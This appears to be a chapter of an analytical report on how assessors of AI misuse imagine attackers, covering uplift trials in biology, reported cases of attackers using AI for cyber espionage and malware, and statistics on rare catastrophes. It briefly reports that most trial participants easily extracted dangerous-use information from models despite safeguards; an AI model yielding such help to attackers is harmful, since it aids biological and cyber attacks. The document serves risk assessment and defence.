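Professional training doesn't necessarily remove the difference. *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* compared how judges, attorneys and people without legal training rated the severity of harms on a scale from 1 to 9. The accidental and deliberate cases covered an equivalent range of damage, but all three groups rated the deliberate harms as more severe. Judges and attorneys rated accidental harm lower than lay people did, but rated deliberate harm about the same. The ratings had no correct answer, so they can't show which group was most accurate.

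In the sum over attackers, intent mainly affects the chance of an attempt. These experiments suggest that it may also raise assessors' estimates of harm, which it should do only if it changes what happens. Suppose deliberate attacks with a model would cause an average of $20 million of damage a year, and accidents with the same model $30 million. An assessor who overestimated the damage from attacks by 79% would put it at $35.8 million and wrongly rank attacks above accidents.

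Nobody seems to have tested this on people who assess AI, and the 79% figure came from numbers shown briefly on a screen. An analyst adding up losses in a spreadsheet would not make the same mistake. But many estimates of harm from a future attack are judgements with no list of losses to add up, so the wish to blame can influence them more easily. There can also be good reasons to expect deliberate harm to be worse, since an attacker can pick the most damaging target and strike again. An assessor who has such a reason can state it and estimate its effect separately.

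### Expecting the worst of other people

Estimates of misuse also depend on what assessors expect from ordinary users. In *Harm Hypervigilance in Public Reactions to Scientific Evidence*, Clark, Graso and colleagues (2023) compared predictions of how the public would react to controversial findings in behavioural science with the reactions that people reported. The two studies covered six sets of findings and had 1,865 participants in all, from representative samples of US adults.

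People consistently overestimated harmful reactions and underestimated helpful ones, even when they had an incentive to be accurate. The average overestimates were medium to large by the usual standards of psychology. People who overestimated harm more also tended to favour censoring science more, though this correlation doesn't show which came first.

The comparison depends on people reporting their reactions accurately. Some may have hidden a harmful reaction or failed to foresee it, which would make the predictions look more pessimistic than they were. Still, this wouldn't easily explain why people also underestimated helpful reactions, unless participants exaggerated those as well.

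A developer deciding whether to release a model has to predict both misuse and benefit. If its staff made the same errors, they would overestimate the misuse and underestimate the benefit, which would bias them against release. This inference is more convincing for fraud or harassment than for mass killing. Clark and colleagues studied fairly common reactions among the general public, whereas a biological attack might depend on one user in a million. An assessor can think too badly of the average user and still underestimate how many users want a catastrophe.

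### Rare traits in one person

The attacker in a scenario usually wants to kill many people and also knows how to do it. Suppose a model has a million users, of whom one in 100,000 wants mass harm and one in 1,000 has the necessary skill. Ten users then have the wish and 1,000 have the skill. If the two traits are unrelated, the expected number of users with both is

1,000,000 × 1/100,000 × 1/1,000 = 0.01

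A hundred groups of this size would contain one such person on average. An assessor who starts by picturing a skilled mass murderer among the users has in effect changed the expected number per group from 0.01 to 1. By the conjunction rule, people with both traits can't outnumber people with either one, but this is easy to forget when a scenario introduces an attacker who already has both.

The traits may not be independent, however. The estimate depends on how many of the ten users who want mass harm also have the skill. The table shows the expected number if these ten are less likely, equally likely or more likely to be skilled than users in general. It also shows how that number changes if AI raises the share of users with the skill from one in 1,000 to one in ten.

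| Chance that someone who wants mass harm is skilled, compared with users in general | Expected number if 1 user in 1,000 is skilled | Expected number if 1 user in 10 is skilled |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth as high | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| The same | 0.01 | 1 |
| Ten times as high | 0.1 | 10 |

If the traits are uncorrelated, AI raises the expected number of users with both from 0.01 to one, and the chance that the million users include at least one such person rises from about 1% to about 63%. Picturing a skilled murderer was badly misleading before, but such a person may now well exist. The rarity of the combination is therefore a good objection to an estimate for today's users, but a much weaker one to a forecast about a model that supplies one of the traits.

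Amodei points out that the people able to release a plague seldom want to. This implies a negative correlation between ability and motive, which makes the present danger smaller but the possible effect of AI larger. The starting point would be nearer to the top row. If AI then gave the skill to one user in ten regardless of motive, the expected number would rise from 0.001 to one, a thousandfold increase instead of a hundredfold one.

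There are also reasons to expect a positive correlation between motive and skill. Someone determined to kill may spend years acquiring the skill, and in a group, one member can supply the motive and another the training. Amodei mentions the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, as a skilled organisation of this kind. A calculation about individuals therefore leaves out some of the danger from groups, although each new recruit might also leave or tell the police.

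Well-known cases can make the combination of skill and malice seem more common than it is. Amodei observes that highly able killers become huge stories because they are unusual. His examples include Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician who carried out bombings and evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. An assessor can easily remember Kaczynski, but not the many mathematicians who never bombed anyone. Research on availability makes it plausible that this affects estimates of AI misuse, but that is an inference, not a measured result.

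Real attackers need persistence and materials as well as motive and skill. If only one in ten people with motive and skill would keep working for months, and only one in ten of those could get the materials without being noticed, the one person in the table would become 0.01 again. AI could also help with planning and purchasing, so an assessor can't assume these shares would stay the same. But each extra requirement needs its own estimate, and a scenario that describes the attacker as patient and well supplied sets both shares to one.

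### The choice of weapon

Someone with the motive and skill for a biological attack might still prefer a bomb. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Abi Olvera draws on interviews with biosecurity professionals who have decades of laboratory experience. They consider biological weapons hard to make and also bad weapons. An attacker can't control when a virus spreads or whom it infects, and a state that vaccinated its own people in advance would reveal its plans.

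On this view, people who want to cause harm still weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each method. For almost any practical aim, a gun, bomb, chemical weapon or cyberattack would serve them better than a biological weapon because it is cheaper, faster and more predictable. Olvera reports only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001. She accepts that AI makes some steps of biological work easier, but thinks it doesn't yet change the comparison much because it also helps people plan other attacks.

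A worst-actor assessment can miss this because it starts from the capability, but real attackers start from a grievance or an aim and can choose any means they know of.

Whether AI changes an attacker's choice of weapon depends on how much it helps with each one. Suppose an attacker believes that a bomb has a 50% chance of working and a biological weapon 1%, and that they cost the same. The attacker will choose the biological weapon only if success with it is worth more than 50 times as much to them as success with the bomb. If AI raised both chances by a fifth, to 60% and 1.2%, that threshold would still be 50. If it raised them to 60% and 3%, the threshold would fall to 20, and anyone who valued a biological success between 20 and 50 times as highly would switch. A method that nearly always fails has more room for improvement than one that usually works, which is a reason to doubt that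 AI will always help equally with both.

Biological weapons are hard to control, which is a serious drawback for a group that wants territory, revenge on a particular enemy or public sympathy. It matters much less to the few people who want as many deaths as possible and don't care who dies, and it might even attract them. Amodei argues that somebody with this motive will probably appear sooner or later, and that the motive favours biological weapons. He also accepts that such weapons don't suit the military-style fantasies of many violent people, so he and the practitioners mostly agree about the typical attacker. They disagree about how much protection the typical attacker's preferences provide against the exceptions.

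The rarity of past attacks can't settle how many people would want to use a biological weapon. People who couldn't make one never had to choose whether to use it, so the record reflects both how hard these weapons are to make and how many people want to use them. Practitioners also disagree widely about how many people could make one. Their knowledge of laboratory work is good evidence about the difficulty, but less direct evidence about what a future mass murderer would want.

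Olvera lists developments that could change the comparison. Automated laboratories might reduce the skill an attacker needs, and severe economic disruption might produce more people with a grievance. Pathogens that affected only people with certain genetic traits, if they ever became feasible, would remove part of the objection about aim. For now, her argument is a reason to lower the estimated chance that a given attacker attempts a biological attack. The estimate of AI-assisted violence should fall by less, because some of those attackers would use the model to plan something else.

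### Harms that have no villain

Ames and Fiske's findings suggest that people may focus on deliberate harms and neglect equally damaging accidents. The psychologists think this may lead policymakers to spend too much on preventing murder and terrorism and too little on problems such as malnutrition. Their experiments didn't measure government spending, so this is an inference too.

In AI, the corresponding mistake would be to prepare for a malicious stranger and pay too little attention to everyone else who could contribute to a disaster. Most attackers described in developers' safety policies are outsiders with a certain level of skill or money. Amodei describes a different kind of attacker, Bruce Ivins, a US biodefence researcher who, he says, seems to have been behind the anthrax letters. Ivins already had training and a job in the field, so an identity check that admits legitimate researchers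 would probably have admitted him.

Other people can make an attack easier without wanting one. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that sell custom genetic material filled an order containing the sequence of a dangerous virus. He also worries that AI companies will remove the classifiers that block help with biological weapons, because each company can save money that way while the public bears most of the risk. A scenario about a terrorist's cunning would leave out these companies' decisions, even if those decisions made the attack possible.

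Developers can also cause harm with no terrorist involved. Amodei accuses some AI companies of "disturbing negligence" over the sexualisation of children in their models, and doubts that they would handle more advanced risks well. He heads a competitor, so he has an interest in the comparison, but he is criticising the companies' conduct rather than their users' malice. He treats the use of AI to seize power separately from attacks by individuals and small organisations. The most dangerous actor in a seizure of power may be a government, which an assessor is unlikely to identify by picturing customers.

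In both the Belfer Center's pre-mortem and METR's example of the biology start-up, people who mean no harm contribute to the disaster. But both end with a malicious user, so neither covers pure accidents.

Nobody seems to have measured whether AI risk assessors spend too much time on villains. Attackers deserve some special attention because, unlike accidents, they adapt to defences. Some safeguards, such as limits on what an AI system can do without approval, work against both attacks and accidents. An assessor can check for neglected causes by taking the harm in a villain scenario and asking whether a tired employee, a faulty update or a commercial decision could also produce it.

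### The outages of November 2026

Many Americans suspected an attack when several large computer systems failed within a week in November 2026. The organisations and officials involved gave more ordinary explanations, which the table combines from two accounts: Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, and Whittaker (2026), in *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?*

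| Date | System | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft's email and office services | Several errors, including a hidden defect in a network fix |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration network; all US departures stopped for over four hours | A router replacement that went wrong |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase's banking systems | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple's app store and music service | An internal update |
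| 17 November | A classified network at the National Security Agency | Security patches, after which some systems did not restart |

The US government said it had no indication that the outages were connected or caused by an attacker. On 17 November the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said he was 98% certain that this was not a cyberattack (Tangermann, 2026, *The Trump Administration Is Absolutely Flailing*). Rumours of a coming blackout continued to spread online, and some shoppers stocked up on essentials.

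Rasmussen Reports' *Tech Troubles* describes a poll of 1,050 likely voters taken on 18, 19 and 22 November, after those denials. In the poll, 46% thought the problems were part of a coordinated cyberattack on US infrastructure, 28% thought they were a coincidence and 26% weren't sure. Those categories leave out failures with a common cause but no attacker. Someone who blamed old equipment or rushed repairs had no obvious answer to choose, so the poll may exaggerate how many people firmly believed in an attack.

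The security journalist Zack Whittaker says one of the first questions he hears about any large outage is whether hackers caused it, and that in more than a decade the answer has almost always been no. He doesn't know whether November had more outages than usual. He suggests that after one large failure, people and reporters become more alert to the next, so a minor fault becomes news. Microsoft had a longer outage in September that attracted less attention. YouGov's survey *Two-thirds of Americans think major tech outages have happened more often* (2026) found that about two thirds of Americans thought such failures had become more frequent, and that 65% were at least somewhat worried about major cyberattacks. PBS News' *Why do people believe recent tech failures must be connected?* (2026) attributes the search for connections partly to human psychology and partly to social media.

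People had some reason to suspect an attack. AI-assisted cyberattacks had been in the news for months, and on 24 November reports appeared of a real breach of an unclassified CIA system, though nobody linked it to the outages. People may also have distrusted the officials who denied an attack. The episode therefore shows that people suspected an attack more strongly than the evidence justified, but not how much of that suspicion came from a preference for explanations with a villain.

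Attackers did play an indirect part in at least one failure. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the National Security Agency's outage on patches for flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. AI had recently helped find those flaws, and organisations were hurrying to fix them before hackers could exploit them. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real Reason Why Everything Seems to Be Crashing* (2026), Adam Segal similarly attributes the wider run of failures to people fixing things fast and accidentally breaking them. An assessor who had pictured only a hacker would have recommended installing the patches quickly, without allowing for the damage the patches could do.

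## What trials and recorded misuse show about the imagined attacker

Assessors can check some of their assumptions about attackers. In trials, researchers have measured how much AI models improve the performance of novices and experts, and AI companies have described some of the criminals and state groups they caught using their products.

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides evidence about misuse into three stages: plausibility, performance and observed use. Testers establish plausibility by getting an AI system to do a harmful task, or something close to it, at least once. They study performance by measuring how well and how cheaply the system does the task compared with other methods. Observed use is what people do with the system in the real world. A worst-actor thought experiment is one way to choose which harmful uses to study before these stages begin.

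An assessor can't infer one stage from another, whether the stage is plausible misuse, performance or observed use. If a model gives one usable answer in a hundred, misuse is plausible, but an attacker may do better with a search engine. A model that performs well may still attract few attackers. Observed use is the closest to actual risk, but the evidence arrives only after release, when it is too late to withdraw an open-weight model, and attackers try to hide what they do.

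### Early trials of biological planning

In 2024 the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, published an exercise in which 15 small teams planned biological attacks. The researchers randomly assigned each team either the web alone or the web and an AI chatbot. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, gives a P value of 0.64 for the difference between the two groups. If the chatbots had made no difference, chance alone would have produced a gap at least that large about 64% of the time.

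Fifteen teams are too few to reveal anything but a large effect, and the models sometimes refused requests that a determined attacker might have got them to answer. The exercise is fair evidence that the chatbots of the time did not transform attack planning, but weak evidence that they gave no help. It is now mainly of historical interest. A year later, Brent and McKelvey argued in a RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), that newer models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. They based this on examples, not a controlled trial.

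Other early trials were also small. The table shows four that appear in the same comparison.

| Trial | Participants | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024, several types of weapon | 30 experts | Claude 3 | No significant uplift |
| Anthropic, 2025, laboratory work | 8 | Claude | No evidence of uplift |
| Pilot trial, 2025, laboratory work | 10 | An AI reasoning model | AI group did better, but too few people to be sure |
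| Anthropic, 2025, planning to acquire biological weapons | About 10 or fewer | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Scores 2.53 and 1.70 times those of the control group |

The last of these contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Opus 4. In 2026 Anthropic tested PhD-level biologists on written protocols and found that AI significantly improved their scores, although even their best plans were not fully viable. The trials suggest that AI's help with planning grew between 2024 and 2026, but they used different tasks and scoring, so their results can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

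### The laboratory trial with novices

Active Site, a non-profit that studies how much AI helps people do biology, ran a far larger trial in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The researchers switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous biological questions.

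Participants had an equipped laboratory, a list of available materials and a goal for each task, but no instructions. The staff who judged their samples didn't know which group had produced them. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus.

Five of the 76 people with only the internet succeeded (6.6%), compared with four of the 77 with AI (5.2%). The P value was high (0.759) because the researchers used a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement, and the AI group did slightly worse. A difference of one person is not evidence that AI held people back.

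The result also does not show that AI was useless. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance if AI tripled them.

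The AI group did better on some intermediate measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059), and they succeeded about six days sooner. A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes with some confidence that there was no large effect.

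Five untrained people in the internet group completed all three tasks with search engines and videos. An assessor who pictures a novice as helpless without AI would have expected none of them to succeed. This doesn't show that the five could make a dangerous virus, because the tasks were simplified and nobody had to join them into a complete project. But uplift is measured against what a novice can do without AI, and assessors disagreed widely about that before this trial.

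### Experts' picture of the novice

Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe the survey in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The table gives the median predictions for the share of novices who would complete the core tasks.

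| | Internet alone | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' prediction | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' prediction | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters' prediction | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

This is some of the most direct evidence about how well assessors imagine an attacker's abilities. Most forecasters overrated both the novice and the AI, and the virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off. They may find it hard to imagine lacking skills they have used for years, though the survey didn't test that explanation. With only 17 virologists, the difference between them and the other forecasters could also be due to chance.

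The forecasters changed their views of the danger only slightly. Both surveys asked for the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Among those who answered both, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They would put the chance at 0.7% if a future trial found that AI raised novices' success from 5% to 25%, so their forecasts depend on much besides laboratory skill.

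### Written tasks with the same generation of models

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of written and coding tasks by researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI developers, working with SecureBio and others. The researchers gave 57 novices difficult questions from eight sets related to biosecurity. Ten had backgrounds such as English or philosophy and alternated between working with AI and without it. The other 47 had scientific or technical training and could program, and each worked either only with AI or only without it. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

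Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The ratio doesn't show how many answers were right, and a modest gain from a low starting point can produce a large ratio. Novices with AI also did better than experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores, but this is less impressive because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

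Almost 90% of participants said they had little trouble getting information with dangerous uses out of the models, despite the safeguards. The models often scored higher on their own than the novices using them. An assessor who expects a determined novice to perform as well as the model does on tests therefore assumes that the novice can get the best answer out of the model and recognise it, which many novices can't do.

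### Why written and hands-on results differ

The two trials used largely the same generation of models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Progress in AI therefore can't explain why one found a fourfold gain and the other no significant gain. Differences in the tasks and in how people used the models are more likely reasons.

Some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching. Both groups in Active Site's trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model. Over the weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was useful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Many of those with AI made little use of what the models offered, and two in five never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine. However, heavier users were no more likely to succeed in growing cells.

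A gain on one task may also do little to help people complete the whole sequence of tasks. AI seems to have helped people grow cells, but only 12 of the 77 in the AI group assembled the DNA correctly. When nearly everyone fails one task, improvement on the others hardly changes how many people finish. A written test gives credit for each question separately, so its score may not reflect this effect.

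SecureBio and RAND researchers reviewed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks and found that wrong materials or methods, as well as a lack of manual skill, could explain why novices failed to assemble DNA. According to Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, the original study counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but many of them had asked for a wide selection that included the right ones. Judging by what people used in their last attempt, only 29 had both the right materials and the right method.

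If 56 people were properly prepared and 12 of them succeeded, the success rate for the hands-on work was 21%. If only 29 were properly prepared, it was 41%. The models had often recommended the wrong materials, and choosing materials was a computational step that required no manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes and handle poorly worded questions better.

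The 41% may be too high for novices in general, since people who worked out the right materials could also have been more careful in the laboratory. But the reanalysis weakens the most reassuring interpretation of the trial, that a lack of laboratory skill will protect the public however good the models become. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) also warn against relying on inexperience, because they think the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

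No laboratory trial of similar size with 2026 models seems to have appeared by early December. In November, the AI company Reflection published a small planning trial in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Novices used either Reflection's new model, Beam, or an existing one, Kimi K3, to plan the reconstruction of a virus, and assessors checked the plans for 14 elements that a workable plan should contain. The Beam group had a lower top score and fewer plans that scored above zero, but the difference was not statistically significant, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. The comparison also measures the marginal risk of releasing Beam rather than how much either model helps a novice, so it could show no difference even if both models helped substantially.

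### How far participants resemble attackers

Most participants in Active Site's trial were undergraduates, and half came from fields related to biology. They were similar to the novice with a basic technical education described in many safety policies, but less like known terrorists. Several features of the trial also made success easier or harder than it would be for an attacker.

| Feature of the trial | Likely effect on the chance of success, compared with a real attacker |
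|---|---|
| The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials | Higher |
| Participants worked on separate, simplified tasks | Higher |
| The models' biological safeguards were off | Higher than with a protected model, similar to an open-weight model without refusals |
| Participants had eight weeks and could not study at home | Lower |
| Nobody could ask another person for help | Lower |
| Participants had four hours of training in using AI | Lower than for a practised user |
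| Participants received hourly pay and a bonus for finishing | Unclear, since an attacker may be more determined or less stable |

These differences affect both groups in the trial, so they could badly distort the success rates but have much less effect on the ratio between them. An attacker who must also find a laboratory might gain more from AI, if AI helps with the search too, or might never reach the stage where its biology advice is useful.

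Averages also obscure how unusual people perform. The worst actor is by definition an extreme case, and a trial with 153 people can't show how much AI would help the most capable novice in a million. Hong and colleagues looked for types of participants who gained more and found none, but they could run this analysis only for the cell-growing task.

Researchers have tested the threat from experts much less than the threat from novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Specialists in a neighbouring field could use AI to fill the gaps in their knowledge. This is plausible, but no large laboratory trial has tested it. In a post on the lessons of the Active Site trial, METR (2026) explains that teams of experts are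 harder to recruit and that success is harder to define when the work is new. The trial tested only novices, so it offers little reassurance about a trained team.

Trials can also fall behind model releases. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and developers released four leading models during it. METR proposes a large trial every six months to check whether the quicker tests are still reliable. It adds that this works only if a developer can tighten a model's safeguards afterwards, which rules out open-weight models.

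### Whether attackers would adopt the tool

Trials measure what people can do with AI when asked to use it. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that most tests of hacking ability also leave out how often attackers would use the ability and how much damage they would do with it. Risk depends on these factors too, but developers often treat a model's success at a hacking challenge as direct evidence of risk.

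Lukošiūtė and Swanda, of the technology company Cisco, list four reasons for an attacker to adopt an AI tool: it cuts costs, lets one person attack many targets at once, requires little skill, or helps the attack get past defences. The damage depends on who adopts the tool, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and whether it brings in people who couldn't attack before.

One example is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. The FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, although an assessor might have expected a surge after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, because AI writes fluent messages cheaply. Another group that tracks phishing recorded a sudden fall in March 2023, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave out free web addresses. The loss of free addresses seems to have affected criminals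 more than AI's help with writing did.

The tests may also have measured the wrong skill. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite the computer scientist Cormac Herley, who argued that some fraudsters deliberately send implausible messages so that sceptical people delete them and the fraudsters spend time only on the most gullible. A more convincing message could be a disadvantage to them. An assessor who imagines the most persuasive possible fraudster would miss this.

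The FBI counts complaints, however, and can't tell whether a person or an AI wrote a message. If criminals replaced human writers with AI and sent the same number of messages, their profits could rise without changing the number of complaints. Lukošiūtė and Swanda's argument that assessors should study adoption has held up better than their suggestion that adoption was low. They wrote in early 2025, when reports from OpenAI and Google mostly described attackers who asked chatbots to fix code or research victims.

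### What attackers did in 2025 and 2026

Reports from late 2025 onwards describe attackers who delegate much more to AI. That November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described the first malware in active operations to use AI to change its behaviour while running. The same month, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign linked to China. According to Qasim's *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (2025), the hackers used Claude to automate large parts of the campaign.

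Attackers' use of AI changed unevenly. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group still described the gains mainly as higher productivity in researching targets, deceiving people and writing malicious software. By May, its analysts were describing use on an industrial scale. Larsen's *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* adds that they had found the first criminal use of a zero-day exploit that they believed AI had helped develop. In September, *AI risk and resilience* (2026), from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, described AI as a participant in some attacks rather than an adviser.

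The table lists some of the cases. The password theft comes from Google's September report and is described by CyberInsider. The Russian-aligned campaign, the students and the Iran-linked operation come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). CyberScoop describes the first two, and Basu (2026) describes the third in *Anthropic report*.

| Reported | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|
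| November 2025 | China-linked group | Attacked government agencies, technology companies, banks and chemical manufacturers, and broke into a small number of them |
| May 2026 | Criminal group | Used an exploit for an unknown flaw, probably developed with AI |
| September 2026 | One criminal actor | Built and launched a large operation to steal passwords and other credentials in under six hours |
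| September 2026 | Russian-aligned group | Spied on more than 20 organisations |
| September 2026 | Chinese undergraduates | Ran an operation that produced exploits |
| September 2026 | Iran-linked group | Used Claude to help target US naval forces |

Some of these attackers did more than tests had suggested they could. In August 2025, none of the models in OpenAI's gpt-oss study could complete an attack on a simulated network without help. Three months later, Anthropic disclosed the China-linked campaign. The two results are compatible because the hackers used a different model and did part of the work themselves. A test that requires a model to work alone can fail to show how useful the model is to skilled attackers who step in when it gets stuck.

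The cases of the password theft and the undergraduates also suggest that an attacker's assumed time and budget can go out of date within two years of a company writing them down. Magic's safety policy allowed its imagined student three months and $1 million of computing, while the criminal in Google's report needed an afternoon, though for a different task.

The reports also give reasons to doubt that an attacker's skill is a good guide to the danger they pose. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 67.3% had used AI to write malicious software or otherwise prepare an attack, according to Aesop Academy (2026), and the share of medium- and high-risk actors rose from 33% to 56% over the year. Attackers used AI less for phishing and more for exploring accounts inside systems they had already entered. Guru, Moix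 and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, conclude that these patterns challenge the usual practice of judging attackers by their technical sophistication or range of methods. A beginner can leave traces similar to a professional's if AI supplies the technique.

According to CyberScoop, Anthropic's September report shows that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers had over lone criminals. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) describes a similar warning from Google. Such claims go further than individual cases can support. States still have more money, staff and time, and can use intelligence that no criminal has. Anthropic says that it chose its cases because they were notable and new, and that they are not typical, so they show that certain things have happened but not how often.

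Biological misuse has also moved beyond experiments. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* notes that earlier examples came mostly from research settings. WDBO, a US broadcaster, reports that the September cases included a request for help making a virus more harmful. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before its release, called the findings "chilling examples" and described them as state-sponsored. If he is right, these users are more like the well-supported teams described in some safety policies than the lone novice most trials study. Their requests are evidence of intent, or at least interest, but don't show that anyone built a weapon.

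### What the absence of a catastrophe proves

No terrorist has killed thousands of people with a biological weapon in the past 40 years, and no AI-assisted attack has yet caused a catastrophe. A simple calculation shows how much an assessor can conclude from a record like this. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is p and the years are independent, the chance of n quiet years in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that would make such a quiet record only 5% likely:

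(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This gives np ≈ 3, or

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 40 quiet years, the bound is about 7.5% a year.

| Quiet years | Upper bound by the rule of three | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% | 53% |
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 40 | 7.5% | 7.2% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% |

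The first row covers roughly the time since ChatGPT appeared. Four years without an AI-enabled catastrophe are compatible with a 50% chance of one each year, so this record alone rules out almost no estimate that a serious assessor would propose.

The 7.5% figure is an upper bound, and the true risk could be much lower. If the true chance were 1% a year, 40 quiet years would occur 67% of the time, and if it were 0.1%, 96% of the time. Reporting 7.5% as the likely risk is the same kind of mistake as reporting the harm from the worst imaginable attack as the likely harm. The forecasters' 0.3% for a very large outbreak in 2028 fits the record easily, but so would 3%.

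Counting users instead of years doesn't give a tighter bound on the total number of catastrophes, even though so many people use AI. If a billion people used it for a year and none caused a catastrophe, the upper bound would be three in a billion for each user. Across a billion users, that is again three catastrophes a year.

The rule also assumes that p stays the same, and AI may change it. Suppose that 20 groups attempted a biological catastrophe over 40 years, each with a 1% chance of success. The chance that all of them failed would be 82%. If AI then raised each group's chance to 10%, another 20 attempts would have an 88% chance of producing at least one success. The past record would not reveal this increase, because it came from a period when success was harder. Safeguards can lower p, so a year without incidents while classifiers are in place is evidence about the risk with classifiers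 and gives no reason to remove them.

Records of misuse short of catastrophe are also less reassuring than they look, because companies can report only what they detect. If Anthropic caught half of the accounts that used Claude for malicious cyber activity, its 832 bans would imply 1,664 such accounts. If it caught a tenth, they would imply 8,320. The rise in the share of more dangerous actors could reflect a change in the attackers or in what the company's investigators looked for. Careful attackers are probably harder to catch than careless ones, so the worst actors may be the least visible in the data.

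Developers see even less of what people do with open-weight models on their own computers. Google's Mandiant can fill part of this gap because it investigates break-ins regardless of the tools used, but only when a victim notices and asks for help. Attackers have therefore done at least as much as the published cases show. Those cases can prove that an assessor imagined too weak an attacker, as they did for some cyberattacks, but a lack of cases can't prove that the imagined attacker doesn't exist.

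## How security engineers specify adversaries

An assessor can correct mistaken assumptions about an attacker only if those assumptions are clear. Security engineers therefore write down what an attacker can and cannot do, and check a design against that description. This practice, called structured adversary modelling, describes attackers using explicit attributes, evidence and rules instead of free imagination. It has worked best in cryptography, where the standard attacker is close to the worst imaginable.

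### The cryptographer's attacker

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers, one of which was that the system should cause no trouble if an enemy stole it. Claude Shannon later wrote that "the enemy knows the system". *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern version, that the security of a cipher must lie only in the choice of its keys and designers should treat everything else as public knowledge. Petitcolas points out elsewhere that designers only have to design as if the enemy has their method, and don't have to publish it.

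*On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (Dolev and Yao, 1983) defines a network attacker, the "saboteur", who can read, block and replace any message. The saboteur is also an ordinary user, who can start a conversation with anybody and receive messages from anybody. However, the saboteur cannot break the public-key encryption, which lets anyone encrypt a message to Bob but only Bob decrypt it.

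In Dolev and Yao's opening example, Alice encrypts a secret for Bob and writes her name on the outside. Bob confirms receipt by encrypting the same secret for Alice and sending it back. The saboteur intercepts Alice's message, replaces her name with their own and forwards it. Bob then encrypts the secret for the saboteur, who reads it without breaking any cipher. Alice can prevent this by putting her name inside the encrypted part. Dolev and Yao prove that this version is secure against anything their saboteur can do.

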